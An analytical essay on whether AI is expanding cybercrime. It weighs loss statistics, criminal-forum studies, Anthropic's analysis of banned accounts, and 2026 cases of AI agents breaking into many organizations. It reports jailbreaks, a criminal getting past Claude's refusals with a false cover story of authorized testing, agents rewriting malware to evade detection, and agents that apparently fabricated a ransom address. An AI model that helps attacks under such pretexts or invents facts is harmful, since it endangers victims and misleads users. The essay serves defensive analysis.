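The amount of harm may change even if the balance between attackers and defenders is stable. Suppose people spend $1 trillion a year by card and thieves take 0.10% of it, or $1 billion. If spending later reaches $2.5 trillion and thieves take 0.09%, losses more than double to $2.25 billion, even though defenders have improved slightly.

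*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a share of payments, so each purchase became a little safer for shoppers. Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, summarized the result in a slide that Schneier reproduced in *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019): "Payment fraud is up, but credit card sales are up even more". The optimists' claim that AI misuse will stay tolerable could be true in this sense even if total losses rose every year.

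### What the loss figures show

The 2019 paper repeated *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, an earlier study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues. Britain's Ministry of Defence had requested it after a defense contractor put the country's yearly losses from cybercrime at £27 billion, a figure many experts disbelieved. Anderson and colleagues sorted the crimes by how much they depended on computers. As of 2012, tax and welfare fraud, which had merely moved online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment card fraud, which computers had transformed, cost tens of dollars. Common scams that existed only because of the Internet, such as fake antivirus software, each brought in only tens of cents per person.

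Defending against the new crimes and cleaning up after them cost at least ten times what the criminals earned. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and that computer owners spent another $10 billion cleaning up infections. Police forces spent about $400 million on cybercrime. The researchers recommended spending less on protection and more on catching criminals.

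The 2019 paper found broadly the same pattern, although smartphones had since replaced PCs and ransomware had become a business. This supports Tabarrok, because Metasploit, Zeus, Mirai and EternalBlue had all become public by then. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that piracy and sales of counterfeit medicines had declined. But the same project found that about half of all property crime was now online. Some of the growth in cybercrime therefore replaced burglary and other offline theft rather than adding to the total.

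These estimates are good for comparing types of crime but poor for detecting trends. Anderson and colleagues trusted many of their figures only to the nearest order of magnitude, and obtained some global numbers by multiplying British ones by 20. They gave no total because they thought it would mislead people. A crime could triple between the two studies and still be listed as costing "tens of cents". Researchers in 2019 also had to decide whether to count damage from state attacks such as NotPetya as cybercrime.

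The FBI's complaint figures cover more years and rise steeply. This table uses yearly totals from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and earlier editions. The average losses are calculated from those totals.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | $17.8 million | $360 |
| 2005 | 231,493 | $183 million | $790 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | $1.07 billion | $3,700 |
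| 2020 | 791,790 | $4.2 billion | $5,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Reported losses grew almost twentyfold between 2015 and 2025. Over the same decade, American online retail sales grew between three and four times and consumer prices rose by about a third, so the growth of the online economy and inflation are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Better reporting probably explains some of it, since more victims may now know that the FBI's complaint center exists. But from 2020 to 2025 the number of complaints rose by only 27%, while the average loss nearly quadrupled. More reporting could explain this only if the new complainants had lost much more than the old ones.

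Cheap attack tools are a poor explanation for this rise. Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses in 2025, and most of it relied on persuading people to hand over money. The five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats (ransomware, other malicious software, botnets, data breaches and the hijacking of phone numbers) accounted for $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. Fake cryptocurrency investments were the largest source of losses, at $7.2 billion. The FBI says criminal organizations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labor to correspond with victims over long periods.

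Criminals made labor-intensive fraud very profitable by choosing victims who could lose a great deal and paying workers little or nothing. They expanded the attack by adding workers and didn't need a better exploit. If AI can do the same work, the market for it appears to be worth billions of dollars already, based on the FBI's figures.

The FBI's numbers have serious gaps beyond the many victims who never report. The total for ransomware, $32 million, is far too low, as the FBI acknowledges. It usually leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and it misses losses from victims who give no figure or who report only to a local FBI office. Rare disasters can also be larger than anything in the series. The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya is about seven times the losses in all the complaints the FBI received in 2017, the year of the attack.

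Chainalysis's estimates of ransomware payments, which don't depend on victims' reports, show no sustained rise in recent years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that payments in 2025 were somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021. The 8% decline in the headline is less certain, because it compares the first estimate for 2025 with a revised figure for 2024, and Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after it publishes. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* explains that the 2024 total grew by about 10% after publication, to $892 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million, which would mean no decline from 2024.

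Meanwhile, the number of victims rose sharply. Ransomware groups named 2,122 new victims on their websites in the first quarter of 2026, up from 977 two years earlier, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). Some of these claims may be false. The groups also mainly name victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse. Even without any extra attacks, the number named would rise by 20% if the share who paid fell from 40% to 28%, but refusals alone are unlikely to explain why it more than doubled.

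Criminals' income from ransomware has stopped growing, although they are probably attacking more organizations than before. Their victims are not necessarily better off, because a hospital that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems and postpone operations. Chainalysis's total doesn't include that harm.

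## Has AI brought new people into hacking?

SATAN, Metasploit and Mirai all left attackers with work that took some skill. Schneier argues in his July 2026 essay that AI is taking over much of that work. For most of history, he writes, skill and ability were the same thing, but computers separated them. The L0pht hackers had both, whereas script kiddies had ability without skill. Schneier thinks AI is quickly widening the gap between skill and ability. He says most current AI systems, including ones well behind the best, can carry out attacks with little guidance, though they still do better when a skilled person directs them.

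Schneier also expects the newcomers to be less restrained. Any doctor can explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives to destroy a bridge. He thinks murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because years of training teach a moral code along with the skill. Someone who gets the ability from an AI system skips that training and often belongs to no professional community whose rules might restrain them.

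### Does training teach restraint?

Doctors seldom poison people, perhaps for reasons other than their ethical training. "Winter", a commenter on Schneier's blog, thinks medical schools also screen out dangerous people. A student with violent impulses would have to hide them for a decade from teachers who can refuse to pass him. Winter cites a medical student in Rotterdam who killed neighbors and a professor after his teachers had judged him unfit to be a doctor. Amodei's explanation is that successful professionals have too much to lose.

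If training teaches restraint, anyone without that training is a somewhat greater risk. But if medical schools mainly screen out a few dangerous people, most untrained people are as harmless as doctors, and AI is dangerous only in the hands of those few. Most restraint probably doesn't come from a profession, since nearly everyone has access to a kitchen knife or a car and very few people use either to kill.

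Schneier's theory fits hacking less well than medicine, because hackers never needed a license. Hughes and colleagues write that the early hackers who broke into company networks belonged to a subculture that prized technical mastery and distrusted authority. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) summarizes a relevant theory from criminology, social learning theory, which holds that people are more likely to commit crimes if they spend time with others who commit crimes and approve of them. Years of learning on a criminal forum could therefore teach someone that hacking is acceptable, as well as how to do it. A professional career doesn't guarantee that someone will obey the law either, since two of the convicted ransomware attackers mentioned earlier worked for cybersecurity companies at the time.

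Schneier's essay doesn't compare trained and untrained people who are equally able to do harm, as a proper test would. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison, because the number of newly able people can matter far more than their morals. Suppose 10,000 people can break into a company and one in 1,000 of them would do so, which makes ten attackers. If AI gives the same ability to a million more people who are equally restrained, it adds 1,000 attackers. If the newcomers are twice as likely to attack, it adds 2,000.

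Another commenter on the blog objects that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, because a defense that stops one of them stops them all. This is partly right, since a million newcomers using the same tool will break into the same badly protected systems. But attackers were nowhere near running out of such systems, according to Sanabria (2026) in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*. His example is the 2016 breach of Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 that still worked. They ranked the companies they could now get into by website popularity, and chose Uber. They used only one other set of credentials before their arrest.

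The Uber case also shows how little skill an attacker needed even then, since the two men paid someone to write a script they couldn't write themselves. An AI system that writes code does work they could already hire a person to do. To bring many new people into hacking, AI has to be cheaper or easier to find than hired help, or do things that hired help could not.

### What people on criminal forums write about AI

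Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde posted the largest study of this question in March 2026 and later extended it. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They searched it for discussions of AI, using words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it). Whenever a word matched, they kept the whole thread so that they could read replies in context. This produced 808,526 threads up to December 10, 2025. They then excluded threads that began before November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895.

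That was still far too many to read, so the researchers drew 300 threads at random and another 300 spread across topics that software had identified. They also had a language model pick out discussions of vibe coding and hacking with AI, which added 2,603 threads. Two researchers read all of these and coded them by theme, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the threads the language model selected were relevant, but it almost always mislabeled what they were about. The researchers discarded its labels, including the 106 that identified a thread as an account of AI helping someone overcome a barrier. They also found that the model's selection was misleading by itself, because it consisted mostly of long conversations about vibe coding, while the random samples showed that other uses were much more common.

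Novices seem to have gained little. "Dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, which their sellers advertised as unrestricted and built for crime, attracted great interest. Many people asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack from these chatbots or used them to make working tools. The people behind one such product eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

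Ready-made scripts were a better choice for most beginners because other people had already tested the popular ones. A beginner who asks an AI system for a new script has to work out why it fails, and several forum members pointed out that beginners don't know enough to describe the fault to the AI. When people posted their own attempts to make malicious software with AI, experienced members often mocked them.

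Skilled users got more out of AI, but they mainly used it instead of looking up error messages and copying code from websites. Most of their success stories were about legal jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. They caution that people judge their own productivity badly, and that those who benefit most may keep quiet about it.

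Guardrails, the measures AI companies use to block harmful requests and ban the people who make them, had some effect. After late 2024, members complained that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Some people switched to open-weight models, which they could run on their own computers, but found them slower and less capable. People also sold fake nude images of real women for about $1 each. This suggests that many customers could not make such images with AI themselves, and the researchers propose tracking these prices to measure how well guardrails work. The evidence on image sales dates from 2023, before Grok, a mainstream image generator, made such pictures easy to produce in early 2026.

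For the newer part of the study, the researchers extended their collection to July 10, 2026, and read another 575 threads closely. The biggest change was that from January onward, large numbers of forum members adopted Claude for programming, as legitimate companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help but complained that they couldn't make money from it. Fake offers of cheap access to Claude became common, so some would-be hackers were defrauded themselves.

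AI did make a visible difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already highly automated. But some romance scammers said they were losing victims because lonely people could now talk to AI companions instead.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI could bring people into crime by taking away their jobs. Forum discussions of AI and unemployment rose sharply in 2025, and by 2026 many members reported that prices for freelance programming were falling. If Lusthaus is right that good jobs keep talented people out of cybercrime, AI could draw in skilled programmers as well as the unskilled people Schneier worries about. This is still a prediction, and the study didn't count anyone who had turned to crime after losing work to AI.

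### Smaller forum studies

The Cambridge data come from forums that anyone can join, so they may miss the best hackers. Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap. They worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, including a few that admit only people with an invitation or a proven record. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers discarded irrelevant threads and those about pornography, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free AI tools. This left 163 conversations, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people.

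Dupont and colleagues rated the technical level of each conversation as low in 40% of cases, medium in 28% and high in 32%. Novices and experts may have taken part in the same conversation, so the ratings don't give the share of novices, but they do show that beginners were not the only people interested. Twenty-seven AI products made for crime came up in the conversations, 21 of them only once or twice. The researchers conclude that in early 2025 criminals were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with real expertise limited to a small core.

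The participants disagreed about how much AI helps newcomers. One wrote that it had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for writing scripts and deceptive emails, but that effective malicious software still took advanced knowledge. Another, who described himself as having some experience, found it frightening to imagine a beginner with such powerful tools. Many also distrusted the tools, believing that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police and that criminal chatbots might be traps or might steal their users' data.

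*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts the discussions of a fraud community on Dread, a dark web forum, by stage of the crime. Most of the talk about AI concerned the stage of building up capabilities. The stages in which fraudsters carry out the crime and extract the money contained more than 1,000 events, and only eight of them involved AI. AI first came up in one of these two stages 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the other after 27 months. This is to be expected if getting the money out is still the hard part, as it was for thieves who needed money mules.

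Late in 2025, Murray asked why the expected wave of AI crime had not appeared. The forum studies suggest a partial answer: AI had made programming easier, but a lack of programming skill was no longer what kept most people from making money from cybercrime.

Forums are an imperfect place to look for new hackers, though. Some posts come from undercover security analysts, and people with a profitable method have reason to hide it. The most serious problem is that someone who learns to hack from a chatbot has less need to ask for help on a forum, so the data could be missing the newcomers whom AI helped to succeed. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI tools worked well for crime, people would be selling them and offering tutorials, as they did with earlier tools. They also found that newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the lessons. Both points are reasonable, but neither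 rules out newcomers who work alone and sell nothing.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

An AI company can see what people ask its models to do, whether or not they talk about it elsewhere. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. They are a subset of those banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques.

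Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used it to develop malicious software, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in. During the year, use shifted slightly toward work inside victims' networks. Use of AI to look for accounts on those networks rose by 8.9%, and its use for deceptive emails fell by 8.6%.

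Anthropic also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up ratings of the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier. They say AI can now perform steps inside a breached network for "less sophisticated actors", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

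The score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it doesn't measure harm. Suppose an account gets eight points out of ten for threat, eight for the model's contribution and none for impact, because nobody knows whether the person ever attacked anyone. Adding the ratings gives 16 out of 30, while multiplying them would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such cases would stay visible, and they say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise from 33% to 56% could therefore happen without any increase in successful attacks.

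They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In the first half of the year, the sample had about one account at medium risk or above for every two below it. In the second half, it had about five for every four. Detection alone could explain this change only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large improvement for six months, but the company was actively looking for these accounts. Claude also improved during the year, which could have raised the scores of the same users doing the same things. In that case the extra help would be real, but it would have gone to people who were already trying to hack.

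The best evidence for Schneier in this analysis is the weak correlation (0.28) between technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in risk. Half of the accounts used Claude for 16 or more techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a well-funded professional group five years earlier. But asking for help with a technique doesn't prove that someone has mastered it, and a person who vibe codes a program with many features may touch 16 techniques and still fail to break into anything.

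The analysis does not establish how many of these people were new to hacking. Guru and colleagues report seeing more people with low or medium skill use Claude in live operations, but they don't say how many, or what these people could do before they had Claude. Because one person can open several accounts, the number of accounts may also overstate the number of people.

### How both can be right

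Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a helpful way to compare this evidence. They divide research on the misuse of AI into three stages:

- **Plausibility:** Can an AI system do the harmful thing at all, even once?
- **Performance:** How well, how reliably and how cheaply can it do it, compared with the alternatives?
- **Observed use:** Do people actually use it this way, and if so, who are they and how often do they do it?

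Evidence from one stage can easily mislead people about the next. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which alarmed policymakers. The exercise showed that this kind of misuse was plausible, but it didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, so it provided little evidence of how much they would help a terrorist. Even good evidence about performance can't show what criminals will choose to do. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

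Schneier's claim that most AI systems can carry out an attack is about plausibility, and there is little reason to doubt it. The complaints on forums are mostly about performance. Even if AI can write a working script for a beginner, the beginner gains nothing if a free download works better. The 832 accounts are evidence of observed use. They prove that people ask Claude for this kind of help, but not that the help worked better than what they would have used otherwise.

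The forum studies and the Anthropic analysis also cover different people.

| Evidence | Whom it covers | Period | What it measures | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge forum collection | People posting on open forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | What they write about AI | People who work alone or in private groups |
| 163 forum conversations | Members of 21 forums, some of them selective | January to July 2025 | Attitudes, products and worries | Anyone who kept a useful method secret |
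| 832 banned accounts | People Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | March 2025 to March 2026 | Requests to Claude and the company's rating of their risk | People who avoided detection or used other models |

Guardrails make the difference larger. A beginner who gives up after Claude refuses his first few requests leaves too little activity for a detailed analysis, but he may well complain on a forum. Someone who gets past the refusals and works with Claude for weeks is much more likely to end up among the 832. Goldstein and Sastry warn that conclusions based on detected cases will be biased when those cases differ systematically from the ones investigators miss.

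The findings agree more than the headlines suggest. In both the fraud community and the Anthropic accounts, people used AI mostly to prepare and much less in the later stages of a crime. The findings disagree mainly about beginners, and the dates of the data may explain some of the difference. Dupont and colleagues stopped collecting data in July 2025, before much of the period in which Anthropic saw the riskier accounts increase. Dates are a weaker explanation for the Cambridge study, which has data up to July 2026 and still found that only people with some skill used AI coding tools effectively. But most of those tools required users to know what to ask for. An AI tool with the expertise built in might suit beginners much better, as ready-made scripts did.

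### The second half of 2026

Such tools became widely available in the fall. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI agent to break into a network. An AI agent is a system that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line. The frameworks' developers had designed them for authorized testing, as Moore did with Metasploit. The frameworks can run on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The one attracting the most attention was Artex.

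Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, reports that tools of this kind help hackers get into company networks within hours. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, says Google's security researchers found one framework that exploited known flaws without human input. The flaws already had fixes, so the victims were organizations that hadn't installed them. The Cambridge researchers had found no serious criminal tools with a built-in language model for sale in their study's main sample, which ended in December 2025. The situation had clearly changed less than a year later.

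This is the strongest evidence so far that AI has lowered the skill an attack requires, because someone whose software can find and exploit a flaw by itself doesn't need to know how. But experts will also use the same software to save time, so we can't tell from a rise in attacks who is behind them. If 1,000 experienced attackers each double their output, attacks rise by as much as if 1,000 equally active newcomers had joined them.

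The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools the AI agents ran offered nothing the typical attacker didn't already have, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. That suggests existing attackers are doing more, but it doesn't rule out newcomers, since a tool that adds nothing to the typical attacker's abilities may add a great deal to those of someone who has never attacked anyone. Google's threat researchers put more emphasis on attackers with few resources. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports their view that AI extends what these attackers can do. But such attackers aren't necessarily unskilled, since the description would also fit two expert hackers without money or staff.

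The closest thing to a count of users is the number of Artex control panels exposed to the Internet. Researchers found 8,427, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the program was removed from GitHub, a website where developers share code. As Mirai's history would have suggested, removing Artex evidently did not stop it from spreading.

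These are counts of Internet addresses, not people. One person can run several panels or change addresses, and some users may be security testers or merely curious. The count also leaves out anyone who hid their panel. Careful attackers would hide theirs, so beginners may be overrepresented among the owners of visible panels. That would fit Schneier's prediction, but the panels could equally be visible because of the program's default settings.

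A better answer would come from finding out whether people arrested for AI-assisted attacks had hacked before and what training they had. Investigators would have to check carefully, because first impressions can be wrong. The ringleader in one recent South Korean case was supposedly a novice but had previously worked in security testing.

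## How much more can one attacker do with AI?

The best evidence so far comes from a South Korean hacker who allegedly worked first without AI and then with it. On October 26, 2026, Seoul police announced they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal and internal records from more than 90 organizations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The victims included hospitals, universities, private academies and golf courses.

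*南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man who studied art and sports, told investigators he learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs. But he had also spent three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company, so he could hack before he had AI. The police concluded that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime. His case is weak evidence for that, but good evidence of what AI does for someone who is already skilled.

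### From 2.5 break-ins a month to 41

박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, for the technology site ZDNet Korea, that the group broke into organizations from September 2025 until early October 2026. At first the ringleader himself ran tools that search websites for weaknesses. In late August he began to rely on generative AI, combining a coding agent with Artex, the attack framework for which researchers had found thousands of exposed control panels. Police say he used AI to break into 60 organizations in a little over 40 days. 何 gives the dates as August 31 to October 13, which is 44 days.

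That leaves about 30 organizations for the previous 12 months, or 2.5 a month. Sixty in 44 days is about 41 a month, roughly 16 times as many. The total is rounded, and if the group had 95 victims rather than 90, the earlier rate would be 2.9 a month and the later rate about 14 times as high.

AI may not explain all of this increase. By September the ringleader had a year of practice, and he may have been working longer hours. The summer months may also have been above the average of 2.5 a month. Police arrested five accomplices one after another between July and September, so he didn't have more help, but the arrests may have made him hurry.

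박 reports that once the attacker used AI, he went after many more targets and chose them indiscriminately. If he had previously spent weeks on chosen organizations and then switched to whatever the software could break into, part of the increase came from easier victims.

The records may also be less complete for the ringleader's earlier break-ins. Only 15 victims had reported a theft, so police must have learned about most of the others another way, perhaps from the hacking records they analyzed. If AI tools kept better logs than he did, police would have missed more of the earlier break-ins. Even if they missed half of the earlier break-ins and he also doubled his working hours in September, AI would still account for about a fourfold increase.

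But the number of break-ins is a poor guide to the harm. Three insurance sellers and three funeral companies lost 4.65 million records, more than half of the total, while the 21 golf courses lost 1.2 million, or about 57,000 each. The published figures don't separate the records stolen before AI from those stolen after, so the harm may have grown much less than the number of victims. These figures are also still allegations, and the first charges cover only the 15 organizations that reported a theft and about 900,000 records.

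The extortion earned very little. The group demanded 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organizations, but only one paid, and it paid 300,000 won (about $227 at the same exchange rate). That is about $32 for each of the seven suspects after 13 months. They may have earned more by selling data, but the police figures include no such income.

### A hundred companies for $5,000

A year before the Korean arrests, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the victims. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude helped decide how to get in and which data to take, and analyzed the stolen financial records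 to work out how much each victim could pay.

The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher, whereas the Korean group asked for an average of about $7,200. Anthropic's account includes no information on payments, so outsiders can't tell whether the larger demands worked better.

The most detailed figures on cost come from users of Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents toward a goal. Its developer says it was not intended for hacking. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) reports finding more than 20 Cairn control panels that criminals had apparently left open on the Internet, where he could watch them work. He attributes 14 of them to one Chinese-speaking operation with more than 1,100 attack projects.

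Fagerland told Reuters that a single hacker was behind this campaign, though his own article also calls the operation a group. The campaign began on September 25, 2026. By mid-October the AI agents had tried more than 1,200 online shops and broken into websites of more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story. The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated that running the AI models had cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts.

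A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred would take about 2,300 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to do that much work. The agents did it in about three weeks by working on many sites at once. At $10 an hour, 23 hours of human work would cost $230, not counting failed attempts, although a skilled person might need fewer hours.

Some of the work impressed Fagerland, who told Reuters that one break-in was "not script kiddie stuff". The agents had found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and got in through one of those after hours of trial and error.

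The 100 break-ins may have yielded little so far. Deere, the farm equipment maker, found no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, the home appliance maker, said the affected site held only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Fagerland thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to shops' payment systems and make money from it later.

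Other AI-assisted criminals have already stolen data they can sell. The security company Gambit documented a September campaign in which attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes another group of Cairn users who gained access or data at ten of at least 19 targets. Their success rate was about half, compared with 8% in the larger campaign, but attackers can choose 19 targets more carefully than 1,200.

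All the attackers Fagerland watched had left their control panels open, so they were careless in at least one respect. More careful criminals may get more out of the same software.

### Anthropic's September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are closer to the most an attacker can currently do than to what a typical criminal achieves.

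Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

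Breaking into one supplier to reach its customers is an old way to multiply victims, so AI doesn't fully explain the figure of 200. AI changed the work that followed the break-in. Each customer's data sat in a slightly different system, which someone had to understand before taking anything from it. Anthropic found that the attackers often didn't understand these systems themselves and left the details to Claude.

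A Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then turned to AI companies and attacked roughly 30 of them in about four days, using a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly each time. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

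The most harmful work by a lone attacker in the report may have earned no money. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. The activist then combined such data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a service for looking up a political movement's supporters by name.

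This campaign ran for a month on AI access that the activist had stolen from Anthropic's customers. ShinyHunters affiliates also used one victim's stolen access for about three weeks. Attackers can therefore spend less than Fagerland's $50 per break-in when their victims pay for the AI.

Anthropic also reports two cases of attackers using a language model to discover new vulnerabilities. Hughes and colleagues could not find credible examples of this on criminal forums. The activist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search security products for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Most attacks in the report still relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and missing updates.

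The report supports the earlier suspicion that states would gain from a tool that lets each expert work on more targets. A Russian-speaking operator whose methods match those of Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the operator's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Separately, Microsoft said in October that a hacking group linked to China had used Artex against hundreds of organizations around the world.

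AI has narrowed the gap between state-sponsored hackers and lone criminals in how many victims each can handle, but states still seem better at getting to a particular victim who is hard to reach. The Russian operator had malicious software for Windows, Android and iPhones, and broke into suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly took data from whichever companies they could get into. CyberScoop therefore goes too far when it summarizes the report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals.

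### A ransomware attack that nobody could profit from

In an attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, a single hacker used AI agents to write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. When one piece of code needed changing, an agent rewrote it in 31 seconds. But the agents had apparently encrypted the data irreversibly, and a researcher at another company suspected that the agents had made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*.

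If he is right about the address, any ransom would have gone to no one and the victim would not have got the data back, so the attack did damage but could not make money. A human crew that made this mistake would soon lose its reputation for restoring files, and much of its income with it. A hacker who spends a few dollars per victim and plans to use a new name next month has less reason to check the work.

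The other campaigns were also fast at different stages. The security company Sygnia described a lone hacker who used AI to do weeks of work inside a cloud system in 72 hours. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported an AI-assisted theft of login credentials that took less than six hours. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Faster attacks give defenders less time to react, but they increase the number of victims only if the attacker moves on to another victim.

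| Campaign | Victims | Cost | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean ring, using AI | 60 organizations in 44 days | Not reported | A trained hacker ran the tools; six alleged accomplices | One payment of about $227 over the whole 13 months |
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | At least 17 organizations in a month | Not reported | One person supplied methods and a cover story | Demands of $75,000 to over $500,000 |
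| Cairn campaign, 2026 | Over 100 companies in three weeks, from over 1,200 sites tried | About $5,000 | Fewer than 100 characters of instructions | Access for later use; data theft unconfirmed |
| JadePuffer | One | Not reported | One person; AI did most of the work | Data probably lost for good |
| ShinyHunters affiliate | About 200 customers of one provider | Partly at victims' expense | AI agents did nearly all of the work in one 34-hour theft | Stolen data and login tokens |
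| Political activist, 2026 | At least 14 of 42 organizations | Stolen AI access | One person directed the agents | A public database of a movement's supporters |

The table counts a break-in to a product support page the same as one to a database of political opinions, and the people who published these cases had reason to choose striking ones. Still, the fastest attackers each broke into dozens of organizations within weeks. By comparison, Lytvynenko, a Conti ransomware affiliate, went to prison for helping to attack 12.

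### Which victims become worth attacking

The Cairn campaign succeeded against about 8% of its targets and cost about $4 per target. By Florêncio and Herley's condition for a profitable attack, it made money if the average break-in was worth more than $50 to the attacker.

As a made-up example, suppose an attacker can choose among 1,000 businesses and succeeds against 10% of those he tries. By hand, each attempt takes eight hours, which he values at $25 an hour, so it costs him $200. With AI, each attempt costs $5.

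| Size of business | Number | Gain per success | Expected gain per target | Profit per target by hand | Profit per target with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $995 |
| Medium | 90 | $1,000 | $100 | −$100 | $95 |
| Small | 900 | $100 | $10 | −$190 | $5 |

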